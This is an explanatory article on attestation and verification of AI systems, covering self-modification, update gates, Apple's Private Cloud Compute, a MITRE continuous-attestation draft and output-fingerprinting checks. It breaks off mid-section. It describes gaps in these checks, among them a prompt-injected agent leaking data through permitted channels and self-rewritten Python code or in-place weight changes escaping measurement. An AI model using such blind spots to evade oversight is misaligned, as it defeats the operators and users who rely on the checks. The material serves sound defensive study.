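# Runtime attestation of AI systems and the limits it places on self-modification

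## What attestation and self-modification mean

In remote attestation, a computer system supplies signed evidence about its own state, and another party checks that evidence before relying on the system. For instance, a bank's server can refuse transactions with a machine whose software it does not recognise. Runtime attestation repeats the procedure while the system runs, rather than only at startup. For an AI system, the evidence may cover the model's weights, the code and prompts around the model, and a record of what the system has done.

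Self-modification is a change that an AI system makes to its own weights, the software around its model, its learning procedure, or the rules for approving such changes. Attestation compares a running system with an approved description. A self-modifying system keeps departing from that description, so somebody has to decide which changes to approve. People disagree about whether a system can safely change itself only in ways that somebody can verify, or whether careful engineering can make other changes safe too.

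### One attestation exchange

Suppose a hospital wants to send patient records to an outside AI service, but only if the service runs the model and code that the hospital's reviewers approved. The exchange takes four steps.

1. A checking service that the hospital trusts generates an unpredictable number, called a nonce, and sends it to the AI service.
2. A protected component on the AI service's machine measures the software, which means that it computes a short fingerprint of the weights, the code and the prompt. It puts the fingerprints and the nonce into one document and signs the document.
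3. The checking service confirms the signature, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares each fingerprint with the approved value, called the reference value.
4. The checking service sends its verdict to the hospital's records server, which releases the records or refuses.

The nonce prevents replay. Without it, the AI service could answer every request with a document it had signed months ago, when it still ran the approved model.

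The usual names for the parties come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. It represents the consensus of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind most internet protocols, but it is an informational document and not a formal standard. In its terms, the AI service is the attester, the checking service is the verifier and the records server is the relying party. The attester produces evidence, which the verifier turns into an attestation result. A reference value provider, typically the manufacturer, supplies the verifier with the approved values, and an endorser vouches that the attester's hardware can measure and sign correctly. The messages can follow a "passport" model, in which the attester collects the verifier's result and presents it to relying parties itself, or a "background-check" model, in which the attester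 hands its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier.

RFC 9334 also divides the attester into an attesting environment, which takes the measurements, and a target environment, which is measured. The target must not be able to tamper with the attesting environment. This matters for self-modifying systems because an agent that could edit the component that measures it could fabricate any evidence.

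Even in a perfect exchange, the attester's state may change immediately after it produces the evidence, as Birkholz and colleagues note. A nonce shows only that the signature is recent, and the signed measurements may be older. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026), a working draft from the same task force, describes an ideal that would cover self-modification, in which the relying party learns that any later change to the attester will follow a policy it accepts. Mihalcea knows of no existing system that achieves this. Frequent re-attestation may shorten the time in which a change can go undetected, but it cannot eliminate it.

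### Hashes, signatures and trusted execution environments

Each fingerprint is a hash, a short string of fixed length that a hash function computes from a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same string. A verifier can therefore recognise a model of many gigabytes from a few dozen characters.

Hashes can also record a sequence. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, describe how the Trusted Platform Module, a small security component in many computers, does this. Some of its registers accept only one operation until the machine powers down: extension. If a register holds the value *v* and the machine is about to start a component with hash *w*, the register's new value is

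*u* = hash(*v* followed by *w*).

Each value depends on every value before it, so the last one fixes both which components started and in what order.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes the signature from a document, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches the document and came from that holder. The chipmaker or cloud provider signs a certificate for the key, which gives the verifier a reason to believe that the key belongs to genuine hardware.

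A trusted execution environment is a hardware-protected area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The hardware hashes the program as it loads and can sign reports about what it loaded. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put an open-source guardrail, a filter that checks an agent's responses, into such an environment on Amazon's cloud and then loaded a developer's private agent behind it. Each signed report held a hash of the guardrail program and a second hash covering the user's message and the agent's response. To simulate a cheating developer, the researchers edited a line of the guardrail in 10 trials, altered a random byte of the report in 100 and altered the response in 100. Verification correctly failed every time. The protection added about 34% to response times on average.

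The same experiment shows that the guarantee is narrow. One of the guardrails, a content filter called Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in the test data, and the report would be just as valid for the examples it missed. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the report as proof of safety. Thomas and colleagues observe that attestation discloses attacks but does not defeat them, and that a copy of Linux inside a trusted execution environment is as vulnerable to malicious input as Linux anywhere else.

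### Which system, what it did, and what it will do

Attestation can support three claims about an AI system, and discussions of it often confuse them. The first is that the system is the approved model with the approved code (identity). The second is that it read particular files and sent particular messages (past action). The third is that it will not do harm (future behaviour).

An ordinary web certificate shows who operates a server, but Mihalcea points out that a compromised server can still present a valid one. Attestation goes further and shows what the server is running, but that may not be enough. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the "hijacked authorized agent", an AI agent on a shared scientific computer that has valid credentials and reads a data file in which an attacker has hidden instructions. The agent follows the instructions and sends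 private data out through its normal encrypted connection to its model provider. Nobody has stolen a password or changed the agent's weights or code, so fresh hashes of the weights and code would match their reference values. Only a check on the agent's actions could catch the attack, so Li and colleagues propose behavioural attestation, which compares recorded actions with limits declared in advance.

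Hardware can attest that a given program turned a given input into a given output, but this evidence about past action doesn't establish that the input was true. As Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, if the program fetched a weather report from a website, the evidence can show that the report came from that site, but not that the report was accurate.

An invented example shows why good evidence of a program's identity and past actions still leaves its future behaviour open. A company approves a program that pays invoices and stores the program's hash as the reference value. The program pays only registered suppliers, unless an invoice's footer contains a certain twelve-character code, in which case it pays whatever account the footer names. The company's testers never tried that code. The hash matches every morning, and the log accurately records 500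 payments, all to registered suppliers. Invoice 501 contains the code, and the program pays a stranger, even though the attestation worked correctly and all the evidence was true.

The hash fixes a function *f*, and the log gives its values *f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*₅₀₀). The company needed to know *f*(*x*₅₀₁), which was settled when it approved the program, but nobody had worked it out. The program was short enough that a reviewer could have found the exception by reading the code. Nobody can yet work out the behaviour of a large neural network by reading its weights.

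A matching hash lets people apply what they already know about a program to the machine running it, but adds nothing to that knowledge. If they have proved that *f* never pays an unregistered account, the proof applies to the machine now running *f*, but if they have only tested *f*, they can rely only on the test results. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a design that relies on tests. It runs safety benchmarks inside a trusted execution environment and binds the results to hashes of the model's weights and code, so that users can confirm they are talking to the model that took the tests. How useful this is depends on the tests. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes a similar limit in a scheme for scoring research proposals, where a poor model applied consistently still produces poor evaluations, even though they are fully attestable.

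All of this also assumes that *f* stays the same.

### What a self-modifying system can change

Whether a system modifies itself depends partly on where one draws its boundary. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) gives the example of ordinary training. If engineers run an optimiser on a model, the model is modified but does not modify itself. If one counts the optimiser as part of the system, the system does modify itself. Neither description is wrong, but a claim that a system is or isn't self-modifying means little without a stated boundary. Attestation requires the same choice, because its measurements cover only some components.

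Within a boundary, the candidates for change are the following:

- the weights of the model
- the prompt, meaning the standing instructions the model receives
- the tools it can call, and its permission to call them
- its memory, where lessons from one task persist into the next
- the code that runs the model, passes it information and decides when it stops
- the learning procedure that produces new versions
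- the update gate, which accepts or rejects those versions

Everything on the list from the prompt to the code belongs to the harness, the software around the model. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that rewrite their harness while the weights stay fixed. It counts a change as self-evolution only if the change draws on feedback from the system's own runs, persists into later runs and leaves the system able to update again. Learning a reusable procedure qualifies, but merely adding entries to a log under fixed rules does not.

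In one result from Wei and colleagues, revising the runtime code and written skills in the harness around GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, raised its accuracy on a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks from 29.89% to 77.58%. A verifier that hashed only the weights would not have detected the change. Runtime attestation of such a system has to measure the harness too, and measure it again after each revision.

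The items near the end of the list differ in kind from the others. Koch separates the rules a system follows, the mechanism that changes those rules, and the criterion by which the system judges changes. A bad edit to a prompt does damage until somebody reverts it, but a bad edit to the criterion also affects which later edits are accepted, including the one that would have repaired it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) likewise lists the layer that decides which edits to accept as one of five parts that a self-modifying agent can alter, along with its update algorithm, its memory, its reward and the range of hypotheses it can represent. Wei and colleagues rule out part of this by definition, since a candidate harness in their framework may revise its own provisional checks but not the final assessment.

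### The update gate and its two errors

The update gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed self-modification. It can be a test suite, a second model acting as reviewer, a proof checker, a human committee or some mixture of these. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) defines the gate formally for automated cases. Let *p* be the current program, *q* the proposed replacement, and *J* a score for how good a program truly is, which may be impossible to compute. The gate is a procedure *V* that always finishes and outputs 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject".

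- The gate is sound if *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1 implies *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*). It never accepts a change that fails to improve the program.
- The gate is complete if *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*) implies *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1. It never turns a real improvement away.

The required property could be safety instead of improvement, in which case a sound gate never lets an unsafe change through. Either guarantee is trivial to get alone, as Moser and colleagues remark, because a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. It is harder to get both, or to get soundness while still accepting enough changes to be useful. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, measures the two guarantees as rates, the share of unsafe changes that pass and the share of safe changes that pass, and several theorems limit how well a gate can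 do on both.

After the gate accepts a change, the system no longer matches its old reference value and needs a new one. If people review every change before issuing the new value, the system can evolve only as fast as they can review it. If the gate issues reference values automatically, attestation shows that the running version passed the gate, and a relying party can be no more confident in that version than it is in the gate.

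### Two views of the limit

On one view, self-modification is safe only as far as it can be checked, because a gate can responsibly accept only the changes it can verify. Improving the part of the system that proposes changes does not improve the part that judges them. Lu (2026) argues in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* that better search finds acceptable solutions sooner but does not enlarge the set of tasks for which the checker could ever accept a solution. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes the much stronger claim that no general method can decide whether a safety property will survive a system's next self-modification. If so, every containment strategy must give up some of the system's freedom to change, a bound on how long checking takes, or the exactness of the guarantee.

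The other view starts from the fact that most ordinary software runs without any proof of correctness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) holds that the risks of self-evolution are manageable with the right controls. A new skill first runs in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment with no access to production data or outside services. If it passes, it moves to a staging library, and a human reviewer approves the final promotion. Version control records every change so that engineers can undo it, and the agent may build new skills only from tools already on its approved list. On this view, such controls let a team gradually widen a system's freedom and learn from small mistakes without strong verification. However, the guide advises that production systems treat changes to the weights as out of scope for now.

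The two views overlap. A sandbox test is a check, though a weak one, and Moser and colleagues, whose theorems the first camp can cite, also recommend sandboxing, timeouts and staged deployment. The camps disagree about changes whose effects nobody has established. The first would refuse them, while the second would accept some, arguing that rollback and tight permissions limit the damage from a mistake.

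That argument holds only if somebody notices the mistake, the damage is reversible, and the permissions still bind the system after it has changed. Wei and colleagues, who favour least privilege and isolation, concede that reversibility often fails, since restoring old software does not heal an injury caused by a robot or give a clinic's patient another chance at treatment after the window has passed. A defender of the first view will add that these conditions themselves need checking. That seems right, but a permission system can be small and stay fixed while the agent inside it keeps changing, so it may be far easier to check than the agent. The disagreement is then about how much freedom a well-checked permission system can safely allow a poorly understood agent.

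## Measuring a running AI service: the MITRE framework

A permission system restrains an agent only while the approved version keeps running on hardware that nobody has tampered with. One way to ensure this is to measure the software as it loads and then forbid any change until the next restart. Apple built its cloud AI service largely on that principle.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024, answers requests that are too demanding for the models on iPhones, iPads and Macs. The cloud model has to read each request unencrypted, so encryption alone cannot protect the data from the server. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a design in which a device sends data only to servers that prove which software they run.

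1. Apple records the measurements of all the code in each production release in a public log. Nobody can remove an entry without detection.
2. Apple publishes the release itself, so that outside researchers can inspect it and confirm that it matches the log.
3. When a server starts, a separate security processor loads a list of the code that Apple has signed for that server. Nobody can extend the list while the server runs.
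4. The user's device compares the server's attested measurements with the log. It encrypts the request only for servers that match, so a server with unlisted software receives nothing it can read.

Devices refuse any release that is missing from the log, so Apple cannot run a secret version. The log does not stop Apple from releasing flawed software, but researchers can look for flaws once a release is published. Apple allows itself up to 90 days between logging a release and publishing it, and during that time devices may trust software that no outsider has examined. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that publication matters because attestation alone cannot rule out vulnerabilities or backdoors in the approved software.

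Apple keeps attestation simple by ruling out most self-modification. Its servers have no remote shell, no debugging tools and no way to compile new code while they run, so a measurement taken at start-up stays accurate until the next restart. An agent that rewrote its own compiled code could not run the new version there. It also could not keep lasting notes on the server, because Apple deletes the data from each request after answering it.

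Start-up measurements cannot reveal an attacker who later takes over approved software through a bug in it. Apple's main defence is to make such a takeover difficult. A working group convened by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, proposes also rechecking the server every minute to look for one.

### A verifier inside the machine

*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) sets out the group's proposal. Confidential computing means running software inside trusted execution environments. The paper argues that most attestation of such systems checks them once, at start-up, and then assumes that nothing changes.

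The document is a public review draft that was open for comment until August 31, 2026, according to MITRE's announcement, *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*. MITRE wrote it with two companies: Fr0ntierX, which develops a confidential computing platform, and Invary, which supplies software that checks an operating system for tampering. Both companies would benefit if customers began to demand what the draft describes. The draft's defences are also unproven as a whole, since MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026) leaves testing them on a reference implementation to future work.

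The draft by Spina and colleagues builds on the roles in RFC 9334 but moves the verifier and divides its work between two components. An appraiser, located inside the protected area or right beside it, evaluates the evidence, and a publisher sends out signed verdicts. Customers run the relying party, which the draft calls the enterprise validator.

This arrangement is mainly practical. A thorough check of an operating system may cover gigabytes of memory, too much to send across a network every minute, and the raw evidence may contain private information. The drawback is that customers see a verdict without the evidence behind it. An appraiser that has been tampered with could sign false passes, so Spina and colleagues recommend hashing the appraiser's own settings and including the hash in the evidence.

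The appraiser's location matters when an agent can modify software. The draft allows the appraiser to run either at a higher hardware privilege level than the application or as a neighbouring container (a packaged program with its own files) in the same protected area. In the second case, only ordinary software separates the agent from the appraiser.

### The three layers

The evidence falls into three layers, which an operator can adopt one at a time.

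| Layer | What it checks | Main evidence | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | The hardware is genuine and its firmware is approved | Signed reports from the chips, hashes of the start-up software, firmware versions, proof that debugging is off | Mainly at start-up |
| Image | The loaded software is the intended software | Hashes and signatures of containers, a list of their components, a log of every program loaded at start-up | At start-up and when containers change |
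| Runtime | The system has stayed intact and behaves as expected | Hashes of tables in the operating system, new programs, outgoing connections, patterns of system calls | Every 60 seconds by default |

**Platform.** The processor signs a report with a key that its maker built into the hardware. The appraiser checks the hashes in the report and enforces a minimum firmware version, because an attacker might otherwise reinstall an old version with a known weakness.

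Large AI models run mostly on graphics chips, which the processor's report does not cover. Each graphics chip signs its own report with a key from its manufacturer. The report gives the chip's model, its firmware and driver versions, and whether its memory encryption is on. A server with eight graphics chips produces eight reports, and if any one fails verification, the whole server fails. This part of the draft is guidance for now because the technology still varies between vendors.

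Valid reports from a processor and a graphics chip don't show that the two belong to the same session. An attacker might combine a fresh processor report with a graphics report saved from another session. The draft prevents this by computing the nonce in every report from the same two values. The first, *c*, is a random number the appraiser has just chosen, and the second, *k*, is the hash of the public key the server uses for encrypted connections. Each graphics chip's nonce is computed from these values by a fixed rule. The appraiser knows both values, so it can recompute every nonce and reject any report that doesn't match.

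Including *k* also ties the reports to the customer's connection. Without it, an impostor could forward reports from a genuine server while reading the customer's traffic. The customer's software compares the key in the attestation with the key used at the other end of its connection, and closes the connection if they differ.

Many services unintentionally break this check by placing a load balancer in front of their servers that decrypts incoming traffic, chooses a server and encrypts the traffic again, so the customer sees the load balancer's key. Spina and colleagues believe this constraint affects most real deployments. An operator can instead use a simpler load balancer that forwards traffic without decrypting it, or set up a second encrypted channel inside the first. Apple's devices avoid the problem by encrypting each request with keys that only the servers can unlock, so Apple's load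 balancers can't decrypt it.

**Image.** The appraiser checks that every declared component is present and unaltered, and that no undeclared program has loaded. The platform vendor sets the reference values for the operating system and monitoring tools, and the customer sets them for its own applications. The customer cannot override the vendor's values, so a dishonest employee with permission to deploy software cannot approve an altered operating system.

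One set of runtime checks covers the kernel, the core of the operating system. The appraiser hashes the tables that route programs' requests to the kernel, compares the hashes with values captured at start-up, and looks for kernel modules that are not on an approved list. More thorough products also examine the kernel's memory layout.

Another set covers the applications. Small monitoring programs inside the kernel record every program that starts, every outgoing connection and the pattern of requests each program makes to the kernel. The appraiser compares these records with a profile of permitted behaviour. A new profile tends to raise false alarms, so operators can begin in a learning mode, where deviations trigger alerts but the service keeps running.

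Operators can change the 60-second interval but must disclose it. Spina and colleagues also recommend letting customers request an immediate check, for instance after news of a new attack.

To get the overall verdict, order the possible verdicts as pass < alert < fail. The verdict for the machine is the maximum over the layers in use:

*V* = max(platform, graphics, image, kernel, application).

A single failure therefore outweighs any number of passes, and operators may not change this rule. They do choose which layers to use, however, and the rule applies only to those layers, so a server that checks only its hardware can get the same pass as one that checks everything. Because a pass alone doesn't show customers which layers were checked, the draft requires operators to disclose the active ones.

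### How the draft protects model weights

Weight files can exceed 100 gigabytes, and Spina and colleagues consider it too slow to hash them at start-up the way the system hashes programs. They treat weights as data and protect them with authenticated encryption, which produces a scrambled copy of the file and a short tag that depends on the secret key and every bit of the file. To load the model, the server obtains the key, decrypts the file and checks the tag. The check fails if anyone has altered the file. The server has to decrypt the weights anyway, so it needs no separate pass over the file. It should record the resulting digest as evidence.

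The tag is weak proof of the model's origin, because anyone who holds the key can encrypt a different model and produce a valid tag for it. To close this gap, the model's publisher also signs a list covering the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into units for the model), and the appraiser checks that signature against the publisher's public key.

Other controls cover the harness. The appraiser hashes the files containing the system prompt and the safety filters' rules. For a model that looks up documents while it works, the operator signs a list of permitted sources, and the runtime monitor blocks or flags connections to others.

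The weights are checked when the server decrypts them. The runtime evidence covers the kernel, programs and connections, but not the weights in memory. If an approved program fine-tunes its own model while running, without starting a new program or contacting a new address, the digest recorded at loading still matches the reference value even though the model has changed. The draft has a place for outside services to report that a model's outputs have drifted, but leaves the format of those reports to a later version. As with a changing harness, the operator would have to measure the weights again after every update.

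### From start-up to a failed check

Suppose the hospital's AI service from the earlier example runs on a server with one processor and eight graphics chips. Every layer is active, and the interval is set to its default.

At 9:00 the server starts. The appraiser picks its random number, collects nine signed reports, and confirms that all nine nonces are correct. It finds that the containers, the system prompt and the filter rules match their reference values, so the operator's key service releases the key for the weights, and the server decrypts them and loads the model. At 9:04 the hospital's software checks the attestation against its encrypted connection and sends the first patient record.

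The server passes a runtime check every minute through 9:47. Five seconds later, an attacker exploits a bug in the program that reads uploaded files and opens a command shell, which isn't on the list of permitted programs. The monitor records the event immediately, but the appraiser doesn't evaluate it until 9:48, which gives the attacker 55 seconds. During that time, the network filter may stop the attacker from sending records to an unlisted address, but it won't stop misuse of a permitted one.

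At 9:48 the application check fails, so the server as a whole fails attestation. The publisher signs a message containing the verdict, the time and a counter that rises with every message. The operator's validator rejects any message whose counter has not risen, so the attacker cannot resend the pass from 9:47. The operator's systems revoke the server's keys, block its traffic and stop renewing the credentials it uses with other services.

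Spina and colleagues describe a server without keys as effectively inert. Such a server can't decrypt any more data, but revoking its keys does not remove the weights or patient records already in memory, so somebody still has to shut it down.

The attacker might silence the publisher to stop it from reporting the failure. The draft recommends treating a server as untrusted after two intervals of silence, which here means two minutes. Credentials that the server already holds could remain valid slightly longer, because the draft recommends limiting their lifetime to two to three intervals.

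The operator then replaces the server instead of repairing it. The replacement is untrusted until it passes every check from the beginning.

An agent that installed and ran a new program would trigger the same response as the attacker, because the checks cannot distinguish an improvement from a break-in. A legitimate change needs a new reference value, so the framework requires an update gate outside the running agent. It does not specify which updates the gate should accept.

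The gate can only catch changes that show up in the measurements. Much AI software is written in languages such as Python, and Spina and colleagues warn that file measurements may miss scripts that a program loads or generates as it runs. A harness that rewrites its own Python could keep passing until the new code starts an unexpected program or opens an unexpected connection. This gap is serious for self-modifying agents, which often modify this kind of code.

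### Who has to supply what

No single company can produce all this evidence.

| Party | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| Chip makers | A signing key inside each chip, certificates that vouch for the key, and firmware updates. Makers of processors and graphics chips do this separately. |
| Cloud provider | Physical security, approved firmware on its machines, and often a service that checks the processor's reports |
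| Platform vendor | Reference values for the operating system and monitoring tools |
| Model developer | A signature covering the weights, tokenizer and configuration |
| Application operator | Reference values for its containers, prompts and filters, a list of permitted data sources, the behavioural profile, and the checking interval |

The application operator has the most influence over what a runtime pass means, because it writes the profile that the appraiser uses to judge the operator's service. An operator could write a profile that permits almost anything and pass every check. The end user, who has the most at stake in a case like the hospital's, sees a summary and cannot inspect the underlying records. The cloud provider sees only the platform layer, because confidential computing is designed to hide the rest from it.

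Customers also have to decide whom to trust about the hardware. They can check some evidence directly against the chip maker's published certificates. In other cases, a cloud provider or chip maker runs a service that examines the report and returns a signed statement, and the customer has to trust that service as well. MITRE's *Annex B Provider Attestation Service Architecture* (2026) lists what was available in July 2026. On managed cloud services, evidence about graphics chips came only through the chip maker's own service, and no provider's service supplied the runtime layer, so operators had to install its components themselves.

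A customer who refuses to trust any such service must treat its evidence about the graphics chips as not applicable. Since the combining rule ignores missing layers, the most cautious customer may get a pass that does not cover the chips running the model.

### The cost of confidential computing on graphics chips

Encrypting data on its way to and from the graphics chips slows a model down, and how much depends heavily on the software. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models with the protection on and off, using the same server with eight Blackwell-generation B200 chips. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, but the paired design makes their comparisons fairly easy to interpret.

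With well-configured software, a model of 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its speed on four chips and about 3% on eight. Another model lost less than 1% on a single chip. With unmodified software, the loss on a single chip was about 35 to 39%. Training on eight chips slowed by 10 to 13%.

Most of the avoidable slowdown comes from sending commands. With the protection on, each command from the processor to a graphics chip takes 15.7 microseconds, up from 3.45. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that sends about 181 commands for every step of text generation. Protection made each step take 2.41 times as long, but only 1.04 times as long when the program bundled the commands. Calculations on the chip hardly slow down. Traffic between chips is harder to reduce, and training involves a lot of it, which explains the higher figure for training.

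These overheads are low enough that speed is no longer a good reason to refuse confidential computing for running a model. However, Asad and Grunseid measured neither attestation nor the time a protected server takes to start, so their figures don't show how much overhead the MITRE draft would add, with its checks of the kernel and applications every minute. Spina and colleagues leave operators to work out the burden of frequent reports from many graphics chips.

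### Trust in the hardware

Every signature in this scheme ultimately depends on a chip. MITRE assumes that the chips work as specified, that their signing keys stay secret, and that the cloud provider keeps attackers away from the machines. If a chip is compromised, its reports may be false, and the appraiser has no way to tell. The draft treats physical attacks, such as probing a chip, as out of scope.

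Apple does plan for an attacker with physical access. It photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing the server, and fits a switch that detects tampering. It inspects the server again on arrival at the data centre while an outside observer monitors. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the system that prepares these servers. To limit the damage if an attack succeeds, each user's device encrypts its request for only a small group of servers, and an outside relay hides the user's network address. An attacker who controls one server can read a small share of requests but cannot choose whose.

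Apple originally ran the service only on chips of its own design. On June 8, 2026, it announced that it was extending the service to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the new servers combine Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. Apple keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every machine in the fleet. For any component that could leak user data, the attestation rests on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so compromising one would not be enough to forge it.

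According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Google's share includes an open-source version of the software that manages the protected machines, so outsiders can inspect that version. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust. Not all the protections were in place at the time of the announcement, and Apple planned to phase in the rest over a summer preview.

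### Permitted behaviour, undisclosed gaps and refusal

The runtime layer detects departures from a profile, so it misses harm that stays within the profile. Li and colleagues describe a hijacked agent that sends private data out through its normal connection to its model provider. This agent would probably pass every check in the MITRE draft, because it starts no unusual program and contacts no unusual address, and the monitors do not read its messages. An attacker who changes a single value in memory to become an administrator would also leave no trace in the evidence. Spina and colleagues exclude malicious instructions to a model from the scope of their framework and leave attestation between AI agents to future work.

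Some gaps depend on the product. An intruder with enough privilege can attach code to kernel functions without changing any of the tables that the appraiser hashes. A product can detect this by listing all such attachments. One that doesn't must list this gap, along with any other limits of its coverage, in the information it publishes with its verdicts. A customer who reads that information can adjust what the server is allowed to do, but an automated validator that checks only for a pass will miss it.

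Finally, a provider can refuse to be verified. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of the security of AI models offered as cloud services, including 50 proposed defences. Customers could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider without the provider's cooperation. MITRE also expects that a verification service may withhold its statements or become unreachable. The validator then withdraws its trust, which protects a customer who is able to leave. A customer who stays has to look for evidence in the service's outputs, for example by recomputing some of them with a trusted copy of the model.

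## Checking which model produced an output

A customer needs a copy of the approved weights and trusted hardware to recompute a provider's answers. This check requires no special chips in the provider's servers, unlike the signed hardware reports in the MITRE draft.

A provider has a financial reason to substitute a cheaper model. The usual way to make one is quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16. This reduces memory use and running costs but slightly changes the model's answers. Providers also make honest mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the service from choosing the most likely words, so some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

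Checking an answer takes fewer computing resources than writing it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time because each token depends on those before it. The verifier already has the whole answer, so it can feed the prompt and answer to the model together and get its predictions for every position in one pass. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that this processes tokens three to five times as fast as writing them. In *VeriLLM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) say checking takes 1% of the resources that writing does, but their formula gives that figure only when the prompt makes up 1% of the text.

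### Why an honest rerun can differ

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

A graphics chip computes a long sum by adding parts of it in parallel and then combining the results. The order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software version and the batch size, which is the number of requests the server is processing together. Different orders can produce slightly different rounding errors. These can reverse the ranking of two nearly equal candidate tokens, and one different token can change everything after it. Willison (2025) quotes an article from the company Thinking Machines Lab that identifies changes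 in batch size, which varies with server load, as the main reason identical requests get different answers. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment from the same article in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the model always chose its most likely token.

Most services also choose tokens partly at random. The model gives every candidate token a score, called a logit, and the software draws a token at random, favouring those with high scores. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. Two runs of the same model on the same prompt therefore usually produce different text, unless both use the same seed, a number that fixes the random choices.

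### Token-DiFR, step by step

Karvonen and colleagues designed Token-DiFR (short for "token divergence from reference") to remove the sampling noise and tolerate the rounding noise.

1. The provider and the verifier agree on the weights, their precision, the temperature, the other sampling settings and a seed. The provider writes its answer with that seed.
2. The verifier runs the prompt and the answer through its own copy of the model. This gives a logit *ℓᵢ* for each candidate token *i* at each position. The verifier always uses the provider's earlier tokens as context, so one mismatch does not throw off the rest of the comparison.
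3. The verifier uses the seed to regenerate the random number *gᵢ* for each candidate and computes *zᵢ* = *ℓᵢ* + *T* × *gᵢ*, where *T* is the temperature. The candidate with the largest *z* is the reference prediction.
4. The divergence score for the position is *z* for the reference prediction minus *z* for the provider's token. It is zero if the two tokens agree. The verifier caps very large scores so that a few of them cannot dominate.
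5. The verifier averages the scores over many positions and flags the provider if the average exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold in advance, using answers that it knows an approved set-up produced.

Here is an invented position, at temperature 1, after the words "The boat drifted down the":

| Candidate | Logit | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 5.00 | −0.30 | 4.70 |
| stream | 4.20 | 0.49 | 4.69 |
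| road | 2.00 | 0.80 | 2.80 |

The reference prediction is "river". If the provider's token was "stream", the score is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If it was "road", the score is 1.90, which suggests a different model, seed or setting.

The shared seed makes the check strict. Without it, a verifier can only test whether the provider's tokens were likely on average, and many different texts would pass. Karvonen and colleagues found that a simple manipulation by the provider reduced the accuracy of such a test to near chance, while Token-DiFR stayed accurate.

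### Activation-DiFR's fingerprints

When two models choose the same token, Token-DiFR doesn't measure how close the choice was. Activation-DiFR instead compares the models' activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes to make its prediction. These differ slightly even when the tokens agree.

The activations at one position form a list of *D* numbers, often 4,096 or more, which is too much to send for every token. The provider and the verifier therefore use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix *P*, which turns the *D* numbers into a much shorter list of *k* numbers, such as 8 or 32. If the provider's activations are *a* and the verifier's are *b*, the divergence score is the distance between the two fingerprints:

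*d* = ‖*Pa* − *Pb*‖.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that random compression of this kind roughly preserves distances, so activations that are far apart usually have fingerprints that are far apart.

An earlier method, *TOPLOC* (2025), records the largest activations and uses 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues found that Activation-DiFR reached the same accuracy with 25 to 75% less data.

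Fingerprints show that the approved model processed a text, but not that it wrote the text. A provider could run text from any source through the approved model and get valid fingerprints. This would save no money, since the provider would still have to run the full model, but a provider with another motive might do it anyway. Where the stakes are high, Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining fingerprints with Token-DiFR, which checks the choice of tokens.

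### How well the methods detect a substitution

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 2,000 prompts. For the honest set-ups, they used two types of NVIDIA chip, ran the model on one chip or split it across four, and included a second serving program. They then introduced faults one at a time, including 4-bit weights, an 8-bit cache (the store of intermediate results that a model keeps while it writes), a wrong seed and a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

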